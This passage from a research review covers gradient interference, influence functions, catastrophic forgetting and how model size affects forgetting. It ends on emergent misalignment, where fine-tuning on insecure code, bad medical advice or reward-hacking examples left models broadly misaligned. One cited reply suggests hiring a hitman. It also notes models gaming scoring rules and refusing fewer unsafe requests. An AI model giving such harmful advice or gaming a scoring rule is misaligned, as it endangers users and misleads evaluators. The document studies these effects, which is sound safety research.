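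The cosine between the two was 0.10 ± 0.09 in the model with 20 million parameters and 0.00008 ± 0.02 in the model with 1 billion. Over many steps, the average matters more than the spread. If these figures held for 10,000 equal steps and the fluctuations were independent, training on the ordinary text would change the artificial task by about 1,000 units in the small model and about 2 in the large one, where one unit is again the effect of one step on the trained behaviour.

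This measurement covers only one task, and only the neurons with the largest gradients in the first layer's feed-forward block. It also comes from the original training on bulk text rather than from narrow training. Huang and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear model, that common tasks affect the parameter updates only through what the model hasn't yet learned about them. A wide model learns the common tasks almost completely, so their gradients become weak and stop erasing rarer skills. In narrow training, however, the damaging gradient comes from the new task, which the model hasn't yet learned, so only the small cosine protects the large model's other skills.

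Interference can also appear in translation, where a model trained on many languages may do worse on one pair than a model trained on that pair alone. *Causes and Cures for Interference in Multilingual Translation* (2022) describes a controlled test with 15.2 million English–Spanish examples. The researchers added between 1.9 million and 122 million examples that paired English with French, Czech, Russian or Chinese, and compared the Spanish results with those of a model trained only on English and Spanish. The added languages worsened Spanish-to-English translation only in the smallest model, and only when the training data greatly exceeded its capacity.

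The amount of Spanish data mattered as well as model size. A medium model with all 15.2 million Spanish examples behaved much like a model a quarter of its size with 3.8 million, and the added languages switched from helping to hurting at the same point in both. So the same extra data can help or harm, depending on the model's capacity relative to how much it must learn. A larger model trained on proportionally more data might gain little.

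Interference also differs between languages, which a single average over them would hide. In *Interference Matrix* (2025), models did worse on a target language when trained alongside four languages chosen for high interference than alongside four chosen for low interference.

### Influence functions and abstraction

Evidence for greater sharing comes from *influence functions*, which estimate how a model's answer would change if one more copy of some text were added to its training data. Researchers can use them to study the same kind of effect as that of insecure code on marriage advice, but they start from the answer and work back to the training text. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) made these estimates in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* for models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters.

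For an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a training text $z$, their estimate is

$$I=\nabla\log p(y|x)^{\top}\,(G+\lambda\,\mathrm{Id})^{-1}\,\nabla\log p(z).$$

Without the middle factor, this would be the ordinary gradient overlap. The matrix $G$ describes how much the model's predictions change when the parameters move in each direction, and its inverse shrinks movement in directions that would change many predictions at once. $\mathrm{Id}$ is the identity matrix, and the small number $\lambda$ keeps the inverse from growing very large in directions that hardly affect any prediction. An influence of 1 means that one extra copy of the text would raise the log-probability of the answer by about 1.

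$G$ has as many rows and columns as the model has parameters, so nobody can invert it exactly for a large model. The researchers treated each layer separately and built its part of $G$ from two much smaller matrices, one for the activations and one for the error signals. They then searched at least 10 million passages of pretraining text for those that most influenced particular answers. Without the correction by $G$, the passages that ranked highest by plain gradient overlap in the 810-million-parameter model had no noticeable relationship with the question.

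In the smallest model, influential passages often shared only words with the question. In the largest, they tended to share its subject or its method. These are some of the published examples, with the estimated influence of each passage:

| Question or answer | Passage for the 810M model | Influence | Passage for the 52B model | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word problem about selling clips | Lawsuit about clips that secure a lift | 0.411 | Worked averages of numbers of friends | 0.081 |
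| Search algorithm with meaningless variable names | Text that repeats A, B and C | 0.149 | The same algorithm in Java | 0.015 |
| Refusal to trade harmlessness for helpfulness | Comment containing "a race to the bottom" | 0.681 | Article on designing goals for AI agents | 0.126 |
| Joke about Justin Bieber as prime minister | News about the band Nickelback | 2.570 | Satire about Brexit | 0.096 |
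| "Inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index" | Economics text on the index | 0.122 | Economics text on the index | 0.055 |

The last row shows that the difference isn't universal, since simple facts depended on relevant text even in the smallest model.

In every row, the larger model's passage has less influence than the smaller model's, by a factor of 2 to 27. So in larger models, influence seems to reach passages more distant in meaning, while each passage contributes less. This is weak evidence, because the researchers chose the examples for illustration and sometimes showed the second or third most influential passage. A larger model may also be more confident of the answer already, which would make its gradient smaller.

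To test whether influence crosses languages, Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English passages for each of two questions and translated the questions into Korean and Turkish. The English passages had almost no influence on the translated questions in the smallest model, and their influence grew with each increase in model size. This seems to support sharing, but it isn't independent of the earlier finding. Each model had its own ten passages, and the smallest model's were influential because they shared English words with the question, which a Korean translation removes. The smallest model may also have learned too little Korean to represent the question's meaning at all.

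Even the largest model generalised in oddly limited ways. The passages that influenced the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. When the researchers reversed the order of the key phrases, the influence fell nearly to zero.

In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions performed poorly in most of the settings they tried, partly because changes in parameters don't reliably correspond to changes in behaviour. Grosse and colleagues estimated influence only for the feed-forward layers of pretrained models, and they expect their estimates to miss cases where training reorganises a model's internal features. These estimates are decent evidence about which texts are connected in a large model, but weak evidence about how much a long fine-tuning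 run would change the model.

### Features shared between languages

A different method gives a similar result without estimating any training effects. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They trained a replacement for its feed-forward layers with 30 million features that people can often interpret. Only a few of these features are active at any time.

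They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features that they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts. Some of them represented smallness and others the idea of an opposite. To check that the model really used these features, the researchers suppressed the "opposite" features and inserted "synonym" features taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym in each language. (They had to insert the new features at six times their normal strength, so the fit wasn't perfect.)

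To measure how common such sharing is, they translated paragraphs on many topics and recorded which features were active anywhere in each version. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. If 100 features are active for the English paragraph and 100 for the French, with 40 in common, the result is 40/160, or 25%. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline, because some features are active in almost any text.

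Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice the proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. The difference was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, pairs that have no alphabet in common. Sharing was highest in the middle layers.

The comparison covers only two models, and Anthropic discloses neither their sizes nor the name of the smaller one. The models may also differ in training data, and any difference in how well the replacement features fit each model would also affect the result. Still, the measurement agrees with the influence estimates despite relying on quite different assumptions, so it is less likely that both are artefacts.

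Shared features also don't guarantee that two behaviours increase together. Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions that activate "synonym" and "antonym" features overlap positively in every pair, even though the features have opposite effects. The contexts are similar but require different answers. In the gradient formula, the activations are therefore similar, but the error signals may point in opposite directions, so training on one behaviour could weaken the other.

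### Fewer but more systematic side effects

The findings of separation and sharing may be compatible, because the studies mostly look at different pairs of contexts. Huang and colleagues compared an artificial ordering task with ordinary text, which have almost nothing in common, while the language studies compared texts with the same meaning. A larger model might separate contexts that resemble each other only by accident, such as a word problem about clips and a lawsuit about clips, and share more between contexts that mean the same thing. Its side effects would then be fewer but more systematic, spreading according to meaning and persisting from step to step.

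Suppose that a narrow task could affect 1,000 other behaviours, 20 of them related to it in meaning, and that an overlap above 0.02 in either direction produces a noticeable change. In the small model, the 980 unrelated overlaps vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.03, and the related ones are all 0.05. In the large model, the standard deviation is 0.003 and the related overlaps are all 0.2. The small model then has about 515 noticeable side effects and the large model has 20. But the average overlap across all 1,000 behaviours rises from about 0.001 to 0.004, because the unrelated overlaps cancel out and the related ones are larger. A researcher could therefore correctly report that side effects became rarer with size, by counting the noticeable ones, or that they grew, by averaging the overlaps.

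The large model's side effects could also look broader if one measures distance from the training text by shared words, because a Korean question shares few words with an English text. A developer might find twenty behaviours that share only a meaning more surprising than 500 small changes.

The evidence supports some parts of this hypothesis better than others. The gradient measurements and the translation results support the idea that larger models separate unrelated contexts. Ramasesh and colleagues also found that larger image models represent different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions. It is less clear that related contexts come closer together. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) reports that gradients for differently worded versions of the same task had an average cosine of 0.543 in Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters, which is high for two sets of training examples.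 In Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the conflict between wordings was about as severe overall and worse in the first layers.

That counts against the strong version of the hypothesis, in which related contexts overlap *more* as models grow. It is compatible with a weaker version, in which their overlap stays about the same while accidental overlap shrinks. However, the larger model was trained with LoRA, so size is not the only difference between the two models. The weaker version seems more likely, but two models are too few to settle the question.

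A better test would use several sizes from one model family, trained on the same data, and compare them after equal improvement on the task. The experimenters would choose three kinds of pairs beforehand: texts with the same meaning in different words, texts with the same words but different meanings, and texts with nothing in common. For each pair, they would measure the gradient overlap, including the optimiser's rescaling, then train on one text and check whether behaviour on the other changes as predicted.

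The hypothesis predicts that as models get larger, overlap falls for the second and third kinds of pairs, and falls more slowly or not at all for the first. If same-meaning pairs separate as quickly as the others, the hypothesis is wrong, and larger models simply have narrower side effects. The hypothesis is also wrong if unrelated pairs don't separate, because larger models would then not have fewer side effects.

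*Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) uses a ratio that could also show whether the effects are systematic. The ratio is the absolute value of the summed changes across examples, divided by the sum of their absolute values. If an update improves one example by 3 and worsens another by 1, the ratio is 2/4, or 0.5. It is 1 when all examples change in the same direction and close to 0 when the changes cancel. For groups of texts where the same response is appropriate, the hypothesis predicts that the ratio stays high or rises with model size. If it fell towards zero, the remaining side effects would be no more systematic than before.

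The experimenters must decide which texts are related before they see the results. Almost any two behaviours fit some common description. For example, insecure code and bad marriage advice can both be described as "carelessness about harm". If the experimenters chose the description afterwards, they could explain any side effect as the result of shared meaning, and no measurement could count against the hypothesis.

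## Model size and forgetting

If larger models represent unrelated tasks more separately, they should forget less of what they could already do when they learn a new task. Most measurements fit this prediction, but the size of the benefit varies a lot, and some studies find no benefit or find that larger models forget more. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how researchers measure forgetting and how they match the models they compare.

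### Pretrained image models

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) ran an early test on pretrained models in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*. They pretrained image classifiers on about 14 million labelled pictures and then trained each one on two small tasks in turn. The first task was to tell apart airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats and deer, and the second was to do the same for dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks.

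How much a model forgets depends on the learning rate and on how long it trains on the new task. The researchers therefore tried several learning rates and recorded accuracy on both the old and new tasks at many points in each run. The best combinations of the two accuracies form a curve, the *forgetting frontier*, which shows how well a model can do on the new task for a given accuracy on the old one. With these curves, one can compare models at equal task gain by picking an accuracy on the new task and reading off how much accuracy each model could keep on the old one.

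Larger models forgot less. A vision transformer (an image model built much like a language model) with 5.7 million parameters lost about 6.5% accuracy on the first task while learning the second, whereas one with 86.7 million parameters lost less than 0.5%. The larger model also learned ten tasks in a row, losing an average of 1.8% accuracy per task.

Size helped on other datasets too, but not equally. The best average error over the two tasks fell roughly as a power of the parameter count. For vision transformers, the fitted exponents imply that a tenfold larger model has about half the error on photographed house numbers and about a tenth of the error on flower species. (This error includes how well the model learned each task, so it is not a pure measure of forgetting.)

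Ramasesh and colleagues tested whether larger models only looked better because they had learned the first task better. They used ResNets, an older type of image network, and stopped training the pretrained ones early on the first task, so that their accuracy matched that of ResNets with no pretraining. The pretrained networks still forgot much less, and the larger ones still did better. Among the networks without pretraining, size made no clear difference. This fits Graldi and colleagues' finding that width helps when the first task is broad enough to work like pretraining. The result without pretraining doesn't contradict the benefit of width that Mirzadeh and colleagues found in that setting, because the larger ResNets had more layers rather than more width.

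The pretrained networks also represented different classes in more nearly perpendicular directions. On a scale where 0 means perpendicular, the average overlap between classes from different tasks was 0.907 in a 101-layer ResNet without pretraining and 0.466 in the pretrained version. The overlap fell with size in pretrained models but showed no clear decrease in the others. Models with less overlap forgot less, as the gradient formula suggests, but nobody tested whether changing the overlap alone changes forgetting.

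These findings concern how training on one small task makes a model forget another. A language model trained on insecure code could forget anything it learned in pretraining. Ramasesh and colleagues tested the equivalent case by measuring accuracy on the 14-million-picture pretraining task before and after training on one small dataset, and the results were much worse.

| Model | Before | After training on everyday objects and animals | After training on house numbers |
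|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, 5.7M parameters | 27.2% | 18.6% | 0.9% |
| Vision transformer, 19.6M | 37.0% | 32.2% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, 86.7M | 47.7% | 43.0% | 30.2% |
| ResNet, 14.0M | 37.9% | 12.3% | 0.01% |
| ResNet, 62.6M | 44.6% | 20.8% | 0.3% |

The largest transformer lost over a third of its accuracy after learning house numbers, and the smallest lost nearly all of it. Larger transformers forgot much less, but both ResNets forgot almost everything. So the headline figure of under 0.5% isn't a reliable estimate of how much pretrained knowledge survives narrow training.

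Ramasesh and colleagues also ran a preliminary test on language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion non-embedding parameters. They trained each model on film reviews and then on Wikipedia. The best joint accuracy on the two datasets rose with model size. This is weak evidence about forgetting, since larger models predict both kinds of text better anyway.

### A scaling law for language models

*Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) fitted forgetting laws to a single Llama 2 chat model, so it does not compare model sizes. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) compared five sizes, from 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters, in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*. They pretrained each model on roughly 100 tokens per parameter and then trained it on one of 12 kinds of text, such as scientific papers,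 emails, code or maths problems. They also varied the amount of data and the mixture, for a total of 1,500 runs.

They measured forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on pretraining text. (The loss is the average negative log-probability that the model gives to the next token, so a rise means worse predictions.) This formula fits the results:

$$L_{\text{after}}=L_{\text{before}}+A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}}+E.$$

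$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of distinct tokens in the new data, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text that the researchers mixed into the new training. The other letters are positive constants, which they fitted separately for each kind of text.

- $D^{\beta}$ is in the numerator because a model with more new data can train for longer before it overfits. The researchers always took the model at the point where its loss on unseen text of the new kind was lowest, and with more data that point came later.
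- $N^{\alpha}$ is in the denominator, so larger models forget less.
- $1+Bp$ multiplies the model size. Mixing in old text therefore has the same effect in the formula as using a larger model.
- $E$ is about 0.05 for every kind of text. Pretraining ends with a very low learning rate, and raising it again makes the model slightly worse even if the new data are just more pretraining text. This part of the loss is not interference from the new task.

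For scientific papers, the fitted constants are $A=1523$, $\alpha=0.74$ and $\beta=0.30$. With 30 million tokens of training and no old text mixed in, the middle term is about 0.62 for the model with 41 million parameters and 0.05 for the model with 1.27 billion. A 31-fold increase in size therefore reduces this part of the forgetting about 13-fold. Across the 12 kinds of text, a tenfold increase in size reduces it by a factor of 2 to 6.5.

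A developer with a larger model may also have more data to train it on. According to the formula, forgetting still falls if the new data grow in proportion to the model, because $\alpha$ was larger than $\beta$ for all 12 kinds of text. For scientific papers, ten times the parameters and ten times the data would reduce forgetting to a little over a third of its original level.

Bethune and colleagues also report that smaller models lost up to 80% of their pretraining progress. Loss falls quickly at the start of pretraining and slowly later, so a modest rise in loss can return a model to a point it passed early in the run. The figure therefore doesn't mean that the models lost 80% of their knowledge.

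The formula predicted the final loss with an average error of 0.49%, but most of that loss was there before the new training, so the error is larger as a share of what the training added. If the final loss is 3, an error of 0.49% is about 0.015, or nearly a third of the 0.05 that the formula attributes to the new data in the largest model. The formula therefore predicts severe forgetting in small models well but is less reliable for mild forgetting in large ones.

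### Counting the answers that flip

A model's loss on web text is a poor measure of which abilities it has lost, and average test scores can also hide forgetting. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly before further training. Afterwards, it gets 10 of those 60 wrong and 10 of the other 40 right. Its score is still 60%, but it now fails a sixth of the questions it used to answer correctly.

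*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) therefore counts changes in individual answers. It defines *forgetting* as the share of all questions whose answers change from right to wrong, and *backward transfer* as the share whose answers change from wrong to right. Both are 10% in this example.

Some flips are just luck, because a model that doesn't know an answer can guess it. With $k$ options, a guessing model is right once for every $k-1$ times it is wrong. If its accuracy is $a$, its lucky guesses therefore make up $(1-a)/(k-1)$ of all questions. Harmon and colleagues multiply this by the share of questions that the model gets wrong after training, and subtract the result from the measured forgetting:

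$$F_{\text{true}}=F-\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}}).$$

They set negative results to zero. For example, suppose accuracy on a four-option test drops from 80% to 70% and the measured forgetting is 10%. Before training, lucky guesses accounted for 0.2/3, or 6.7%, of the answers, and after training, 30% of the answers are wrong. The correction is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, which leaves 8%. The paper gives about 6% for this example, but that doesn't follow from its formula.

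The correction is probably too small. A model that had to guess an answer before training will often have to guess it again, and on a four-option question a fresh guess is wrong 75% of the time, not 30%. If a model knows half of the answers, guesses the rest, and doesn't change between two tests, chance alone flips 9.4% of the questions from right to wrong. The formula subtracts only 4.7%, so 4.7% remains as apparent forgetting. For a model that knows 72% of the answers, 3.8% remains. Larger models could seem to forget less partly because they guess less.

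Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to existing open models on 12 benchmarks. The table shows what happened when the developer turned Qwen2.5 base models and their code-specialised versions into chat models. All figures are percentages. Those for answers known, forgotten and newly correct are corrected for guessing.

| Base model | Known before | Forgotten | Forgotten, as a share of known | Newly correct |
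|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 50.2 | 8.5 | 17 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 58.6 | 8.2 | 14 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 69.7 | 8.0 | 11 | 8.9 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 72.3 | 6.7 | 9 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 3B | 48.2 | 13.0 | 27 | 7.4 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 7B | 57.6 | 10.9 | 19 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 14B | 66.2 | 8.9 | 13 | 8.6 |
| Qwen2.5 Coder, 32B | 72.2 | 8.4 | 12 | 7.6 |

Forgetting fell with model size in both families, by 1.8 points in the general models and 4.6 points in the code models. The guessing problem could account for about half of the drop in the general models if they make a new guess each time, but the drop in the code models is too large for guessing to explain.

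Harmon and colleagues contradict themselves about backward transfer, in which training corrects answers a model previously got wrong. They describe it as rising with model size in their discussion of the results and as falling in their summary. Their table shows it rising from 3 to 7 billion parameters and then falling. However, larger models had fewer wrong answers to correct, and the share of those answers that training corrected rises steadily with size, from 21% to 30% in the general models and from 14% to 27% in the code models.

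Forgetting also increased in some categories, which the average does not show. In the general models, forgetting on logic questions fell from 10.9% at 3 billion parameters to 4.6% at 32 billion, but on questions about sports and films it rose from 11.7% to 15.2%. In a mixed category of facts, story comprehension and counting, it was 6.8% in the smallest model, 23.4% at 14 billion and 15.3% at 32 billion. Some of this may come from the prompts, since the base models saw worked examples and the chat models did not. Still, a larger model can evidently forget less overall but more in a particular area.

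### Studies that found no benefit

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) found the opposite in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning*. They trained models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on a series of tasks. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, the larger models forgot more domain knowledge and reasoning.

Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, found no consistent trend over a much wider range of sizes. They trained seven chat models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 4 to 80 billion parameters, on legal or medical data. They then ran tests from 28 benchmarks and expressed each score relative to the original model's. The largest, Qwen 3 Next, is a mixture-of-experts model with 80 billion parameters in total, but it would rank much lower by the number it uses for each token.

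Thede and colleagues found no consistent trend with model size overall, but size did make a difference on some tests. After supervised fine-tuning, the smaller models got worse at citing sources. Small and medium models had the largest losses in mathematics, in answering underspecified requests, and in how much of the relevant information their replies covered. Code, reasoning and multilingual tests showed no clear relationship with size. The differences mostly favoured larger models, so these results agree better with the Qwen2.5 figures than with those of Luo and colleagues.

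The comparison includes few models per family, and the families differed a lot. After supervised training on legal data, scores for factual knowledge and skills fell by 11.3% in the Gemma models and 4.3% in the Llama models, while the Qwen models were stable. These differences could easily hide a moderate effect of model size.

### Larger models have more to lose

A model that scores 30% on a four-option test can lose only about 5 points before it falls to chance, while a model that scores 60% can lose 35. If both forget a fifth of what they know, the first drops by about 1 point and the second by about 7, so the better model seems to forget far more when forgetting is measured in points.

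In Harmon and colleagues' data, the trend with model size depends on how forgetting is measured. After Qwen's developer trained the base models further on large amounts of code, they forgot 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% of all test answers as size rose from 3 to 32 billion parameters, with no steady trend. But as a share of what each model knew before, forgetting fell at every step, from 13% to 9%. The two measures also differ for the vision transformers. After training on house numbers, the middle-sized one lost more percentage points of accuracy than the smallest, but a smaller share of its original accuracy.

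This is also the most likely explanation of the results of Luo and colleagues, though only their scores before training could confirm it.

The relative scores in *CapTrack* can still be misleading for tests with few options. Suppose that on a two-option test, a small model falls from 60% to 55% and a large one from 90% to 85%. The relative drops are 8% and 6%. After a correction for guessing, the small model went from knowing 20% of the answers to 10%, a loss of half, and the large model went from 80% to 70%, a loss of an eighth. Both raw points and relative scores therefore understate how much worse the small model did.

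The share of knowledge lost is the better measure of how well a model retains knowledge. Someone who relies on the larger model may care more about how many questions it no longer answers correctly.

### Learning rates and unequal task gain

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) show in *Forgetting in Language Models* that forgetting depends heavily on the learning rate. They pretrained models with 6 million parameters on English until all had the same loss, then trained them on Spanish until all again had the same loss. Models with a lower learning rate in the Spanish stage forgot less English but needed more steps. Below a certain rate, halving it doubled the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. A *high* learning rate during pretraining also reduced later forgetting.

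Bethune and colleagues set each model's learning rate for the new data at one-thirtieth of its peak pretraining rate. That peak was 0.001 for the three smaller models and 0.0003 for the two larger ones, so part of the benefit they attribute to size in their scaling law may come from the larger models' lower learning rates.

One of their checks makes it unlikely that the lower learning rate fully explains why the larger models forgot less. They fitted the formula to the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, using up to 3 million tokens of new data. They then predicted the results for the two larger models with 9 and 30 million tokens. If the learning rate were the main reason, the formula should have greatly overestimated the larger models' forgetting, but its average error was only 0.83%. On a total loss of 3, that error is 0.025, about half of the forgetting in the earlier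 example for the largest model, so the check rules out a large effect of the learning rate but not a moderate one.

Using the same learning rate for every model may not make a comparison of sizes fairer. Thede and colleagues used one training configuration for models from 4 to 80 billion parameters, while Bethune and colleagues, like many developers, used lower learning rates for their largest models. If the shared configuration was relatively aggressive for the 70- and 80-billion-parameter models, it could have offset some of the benefit of their size.

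It also doesn't guarantee equal task gain, since a large model may learn more from the same 60,000 examples than a small one does.

Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes at equal task gain. They pretrained the models to the same loss on English and then trained each one until it reached a fixed loss on Spanish. The larger models forgot less. They also forgot less when the researchers matched losses in the same way for educational web text followed by mathematical text. Differences in starting loss or in how much the models had to learn therefore cannot explain the result. This is the cleanest evidence that size protects language models from forgetting, although the models were small. However, larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so they had also had less pretraining, which could explain why they forgot less.

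### Spare capacity and pretraining tokens per parameter

A language model can store a limited amount of information, typically 2 to 4 bits per parameter according to earlier work that Marek and colleagues cite. At that rate, a model with 6 million parameters could store at most about 3 megabytes. If pretraining has already filled that space, the model can learn Spanish only by overwriting something else.

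To test this, they compared two models of that size. One had been pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter, close to the usual recommendation for making the best use of a fixed computing budget. The other had been pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 billion tokens in all. During the Spanish training, the researchers penalised changes in the models' predictions on text like their pretraining data. The first model got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the second could improve its Spanish only by losing some of its English. With a strong penalty, small or heavily pretrained models failed to reach the target loss even after 100 passes over the data. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) had made a similar argument in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*.

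Ramasesh and colleagues found that longer pretraining *improved* the forgetting frontier of their image models. They measured how much a model forgot of a small task it had learned after pretraining, whereas Marek and colleagues measured how much it forgot of the pretraining itself. More pretraining gives a model better features for small tasks, so the two results may be compatible: a long-pretrained model might retain a small task very well and still lose more of its pretraining.

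The capacity explanation complicates comparisons within a family of commercial models. If a developer trains every size on the same text, a 3-billion-parameter model gets over ten times as many tokens per parameter as a 32-billion one. It will then have less spare capacity and forget more. This may account for some of the benefit of size in the Qwen2.5 results, and that part would disappear if the developer trained the larger model on ten times as many tokens.

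Differences in pretraining per parameter can't explain the scaling law of Bethune and colleagues, whose larger models forgot less even though all the models had roughly 100 tokens per parameter. The two studies make up for each other's main weaknesses fairly well, since Marek and colleagues matched the starting loss and the task gain, while Bethune and colleagues matched the amount of pretraining per parameter. A single experiment that matched all three would be better. Most likely, size itself reduces forgetting and very long pretraining can offset some of that advantage.

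Capacity doesn't help explain Luo and colleagues' contrary finding that smaller models forgot less. Smaller models are usually nearer to their capacity limit, so they should have forgotten more. Capacity might explain some of the differences between the model families that Thede and colleagues tested, since a model's age, training data and tokens per parameter vary between developers, but nobody has tested this.

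Applying any of these findings to frontier models is extrapolation, because the carefully controlled experiments stop at 1.27 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 comparison goes up to 32 billion, but Harmon and colleagues didn't control how the developer trained each model.

### Replay

Mixing old data into the new training, called *replay*, can reduce forgetting more than using a larger model does. Bethune and colleagues found that a training mix with 1% pretraining text prevented most forgetting, with hardly any effect on how well the model learned the new text. By their formula, 1% replay reduces forgetting as much as making the model 3.9 times as large when the new text is Wikipedia articles, 6.4 times when it is scientific papers, and 92 times when it is maths problems, which differ most from ordinary web text. A model with 41 million parameters trained on scientific papers with 1% replay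 should therefore forget roughly as much as one with 264 million parameters trained on them without replay.

The amounts of old text are small. In one run, the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of it when it reached its best result on the new data. Variety still matters. When the researchers repeated a small stock of old text many times in a long run, the model overfitted to it too and forgot more of the rest.

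Developers who adapt someone else's model usually don't have its pretraining data. Marek and colleagues showed that the model can generate a substitute. They trained a tiny model with 2 million parameters on addition, then on reversing, sorting and modular addition of digits. Without replay of old examples, training on each new task wiped out the model's ability to do the earlier ones. When they had the model write examples of the old tasks before each new stage and added these to the training data, it forgot nothing.

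The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, which the researchers trained to write Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Given only the marker that starts a text, the model produced text such as article titles and Python code. The researchers penalised the KL divergence between the new model's predictions and the original's on this text, which almost entirely prevented losses on three tests of general knowledge and science. Ordinary training on another developer's pretraining data increased forgetting, perhaps because the model then had two new kinds of text to learn.

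Model size still affected forgetting when replay was used, but less. Among models with the same pretraining loss, the larger ones forgot less even under a strong KL penalty, though the penalty had already removed most of the forgetting. Whether replay is used can therefore affect a comparison between models more than their size does, and a small model with replay may well keep more of its abilities than a much larger one without it.

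Replay directly protects only the behaviour that the old text exercises. A penalty on article titles and Python code doesn't constrain what the model tells a user fed up with their husband, except through any shared parameters. Marek and colleagues measured general knowledge, not advice, so it is an open question whether this kind of replay would have prevented the emergent misalignment in GPT-4o.

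### Changed dispositions

Forgetting scores sometimes count a change in how a model responds as lost knowledge. Harmon and colleagues found that code-trained Qwen models seemed to have forgotten a great deal when they answered ordinary chat prompts. Asked who the president was, such a model might answer and then keep writing code, so the scoring program couldn't find the answer. Much of the missing knowledge came back when the prompt included a few worked examples, so training had changed the models' responses more than their knowledge. The same was true of another model, trained to reason about code, which didn't give the letter of its chosen option when the options were numbers.

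The opposite error, overlooking harm, is more serious for the study of side effects. Thede and colleagues found that after the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on legal data, its multilingual scores dropped by 16.4% and its replies became less detailed. But it scored 0.4% higher on a test of factual knowledge and 0.7% higher on a test of instruction following, so anyone who looked only at those two scores would have missed the harm.

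The changes in default behaviour were larger in other models. Supervised training on legal data made the Gemma models 54.9% less likely to attempt a request with missing information and made their replies 39.3% less verbose. Preference training on the same domain made the Llama models refuse 7.1% fewer unsafe requests. Neither the drop in refusals nor changes in formatting, such as the use of bullet points and tables, had a clear relationship with model size. Larger models may therefore retain more of their knowledge without retaining more of their default behaviour.

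Even these broader tests would probably miss emergent misalignment. They check whether the model refuses unsafe requests, and they score its replies to open questions for coverage, length and format. But the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave its worst answers to innocent questions, and a reply that suggests hiring a hitman could still score well if it is concise, well formatted and relevant to the user's complaint.

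## Model size and emergent misalignment

Larger models tend to forget less after narrow training, but several studies have found more emergent misalignment in them. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI's models and for the very largest open models. The results conflict for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, in one case for the same pair of models.

### OpenAI's models and early follow-ups

Betley and colleagues also trained the newer GPT-4.1 on insecure code, and its misalignment rate was about 50%, compared with about 20% for GPT-4o. In the supplement to their paper, they report less misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini than in GPT-4.1, almost none in GPT-4o-mini, and very low levels in the older GPT-3.5.

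OpenAI doesn't disclose the sizes of these models. The best comparisons are between GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 and the "mini" version from the same generation, which is presumably smaller. In both generations, the full model shows more misalignment than the mini. Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 is less informative because they differ in age and training, and outsiders can't tell which has more parameters. The mini models are also less capable, so the comparisons within a generation can't separate the effect of parameter count from the effect of capability.

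Betley and colleagues call the evidence very consistent and cite three studies of open models. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) found a weak upward trend in misalignment with model size across nine models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The other two studies found more misalignment in Qwen3-32B (32 billion parameters) than in Qwen3-8B (8 billion). According to Schreiber and Goldstein, training on bad medical advice in *Thought Crime* by Chua, Betley and colleagues (2025) led to a misalignment rate of about 42% in the larger model and 0 to 9% in the smaller one, but insecure code had no effect on the larger model. In *School of Reward Hacks*, Taylor, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of gaming a scoring rule. Schreiber and Goldstein describe the resulting misalignment as weak or absent in both Qwen3 models.

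### Insecure code in 13 models

Schreiber and Goldstein ran the broadest comparison of sizes, with GPT-4o and 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained each open model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and, as a control, trained another copy on secure code, using two random seeds for nearly every model. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, then rated 720 completions per trained model from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The table shows the control's average rating minus that of the insecure-code model, so a positive number means insecure code made the model less aligned. Asterisks mark differences significant at the 5% level.

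| Model | Total parameters | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671B | 3.06* | 4.42* | 3.74 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, base | 671B | 1.34 | 2.29* | 1.82 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235B | 1.02* | 1.21* | 1.12 |
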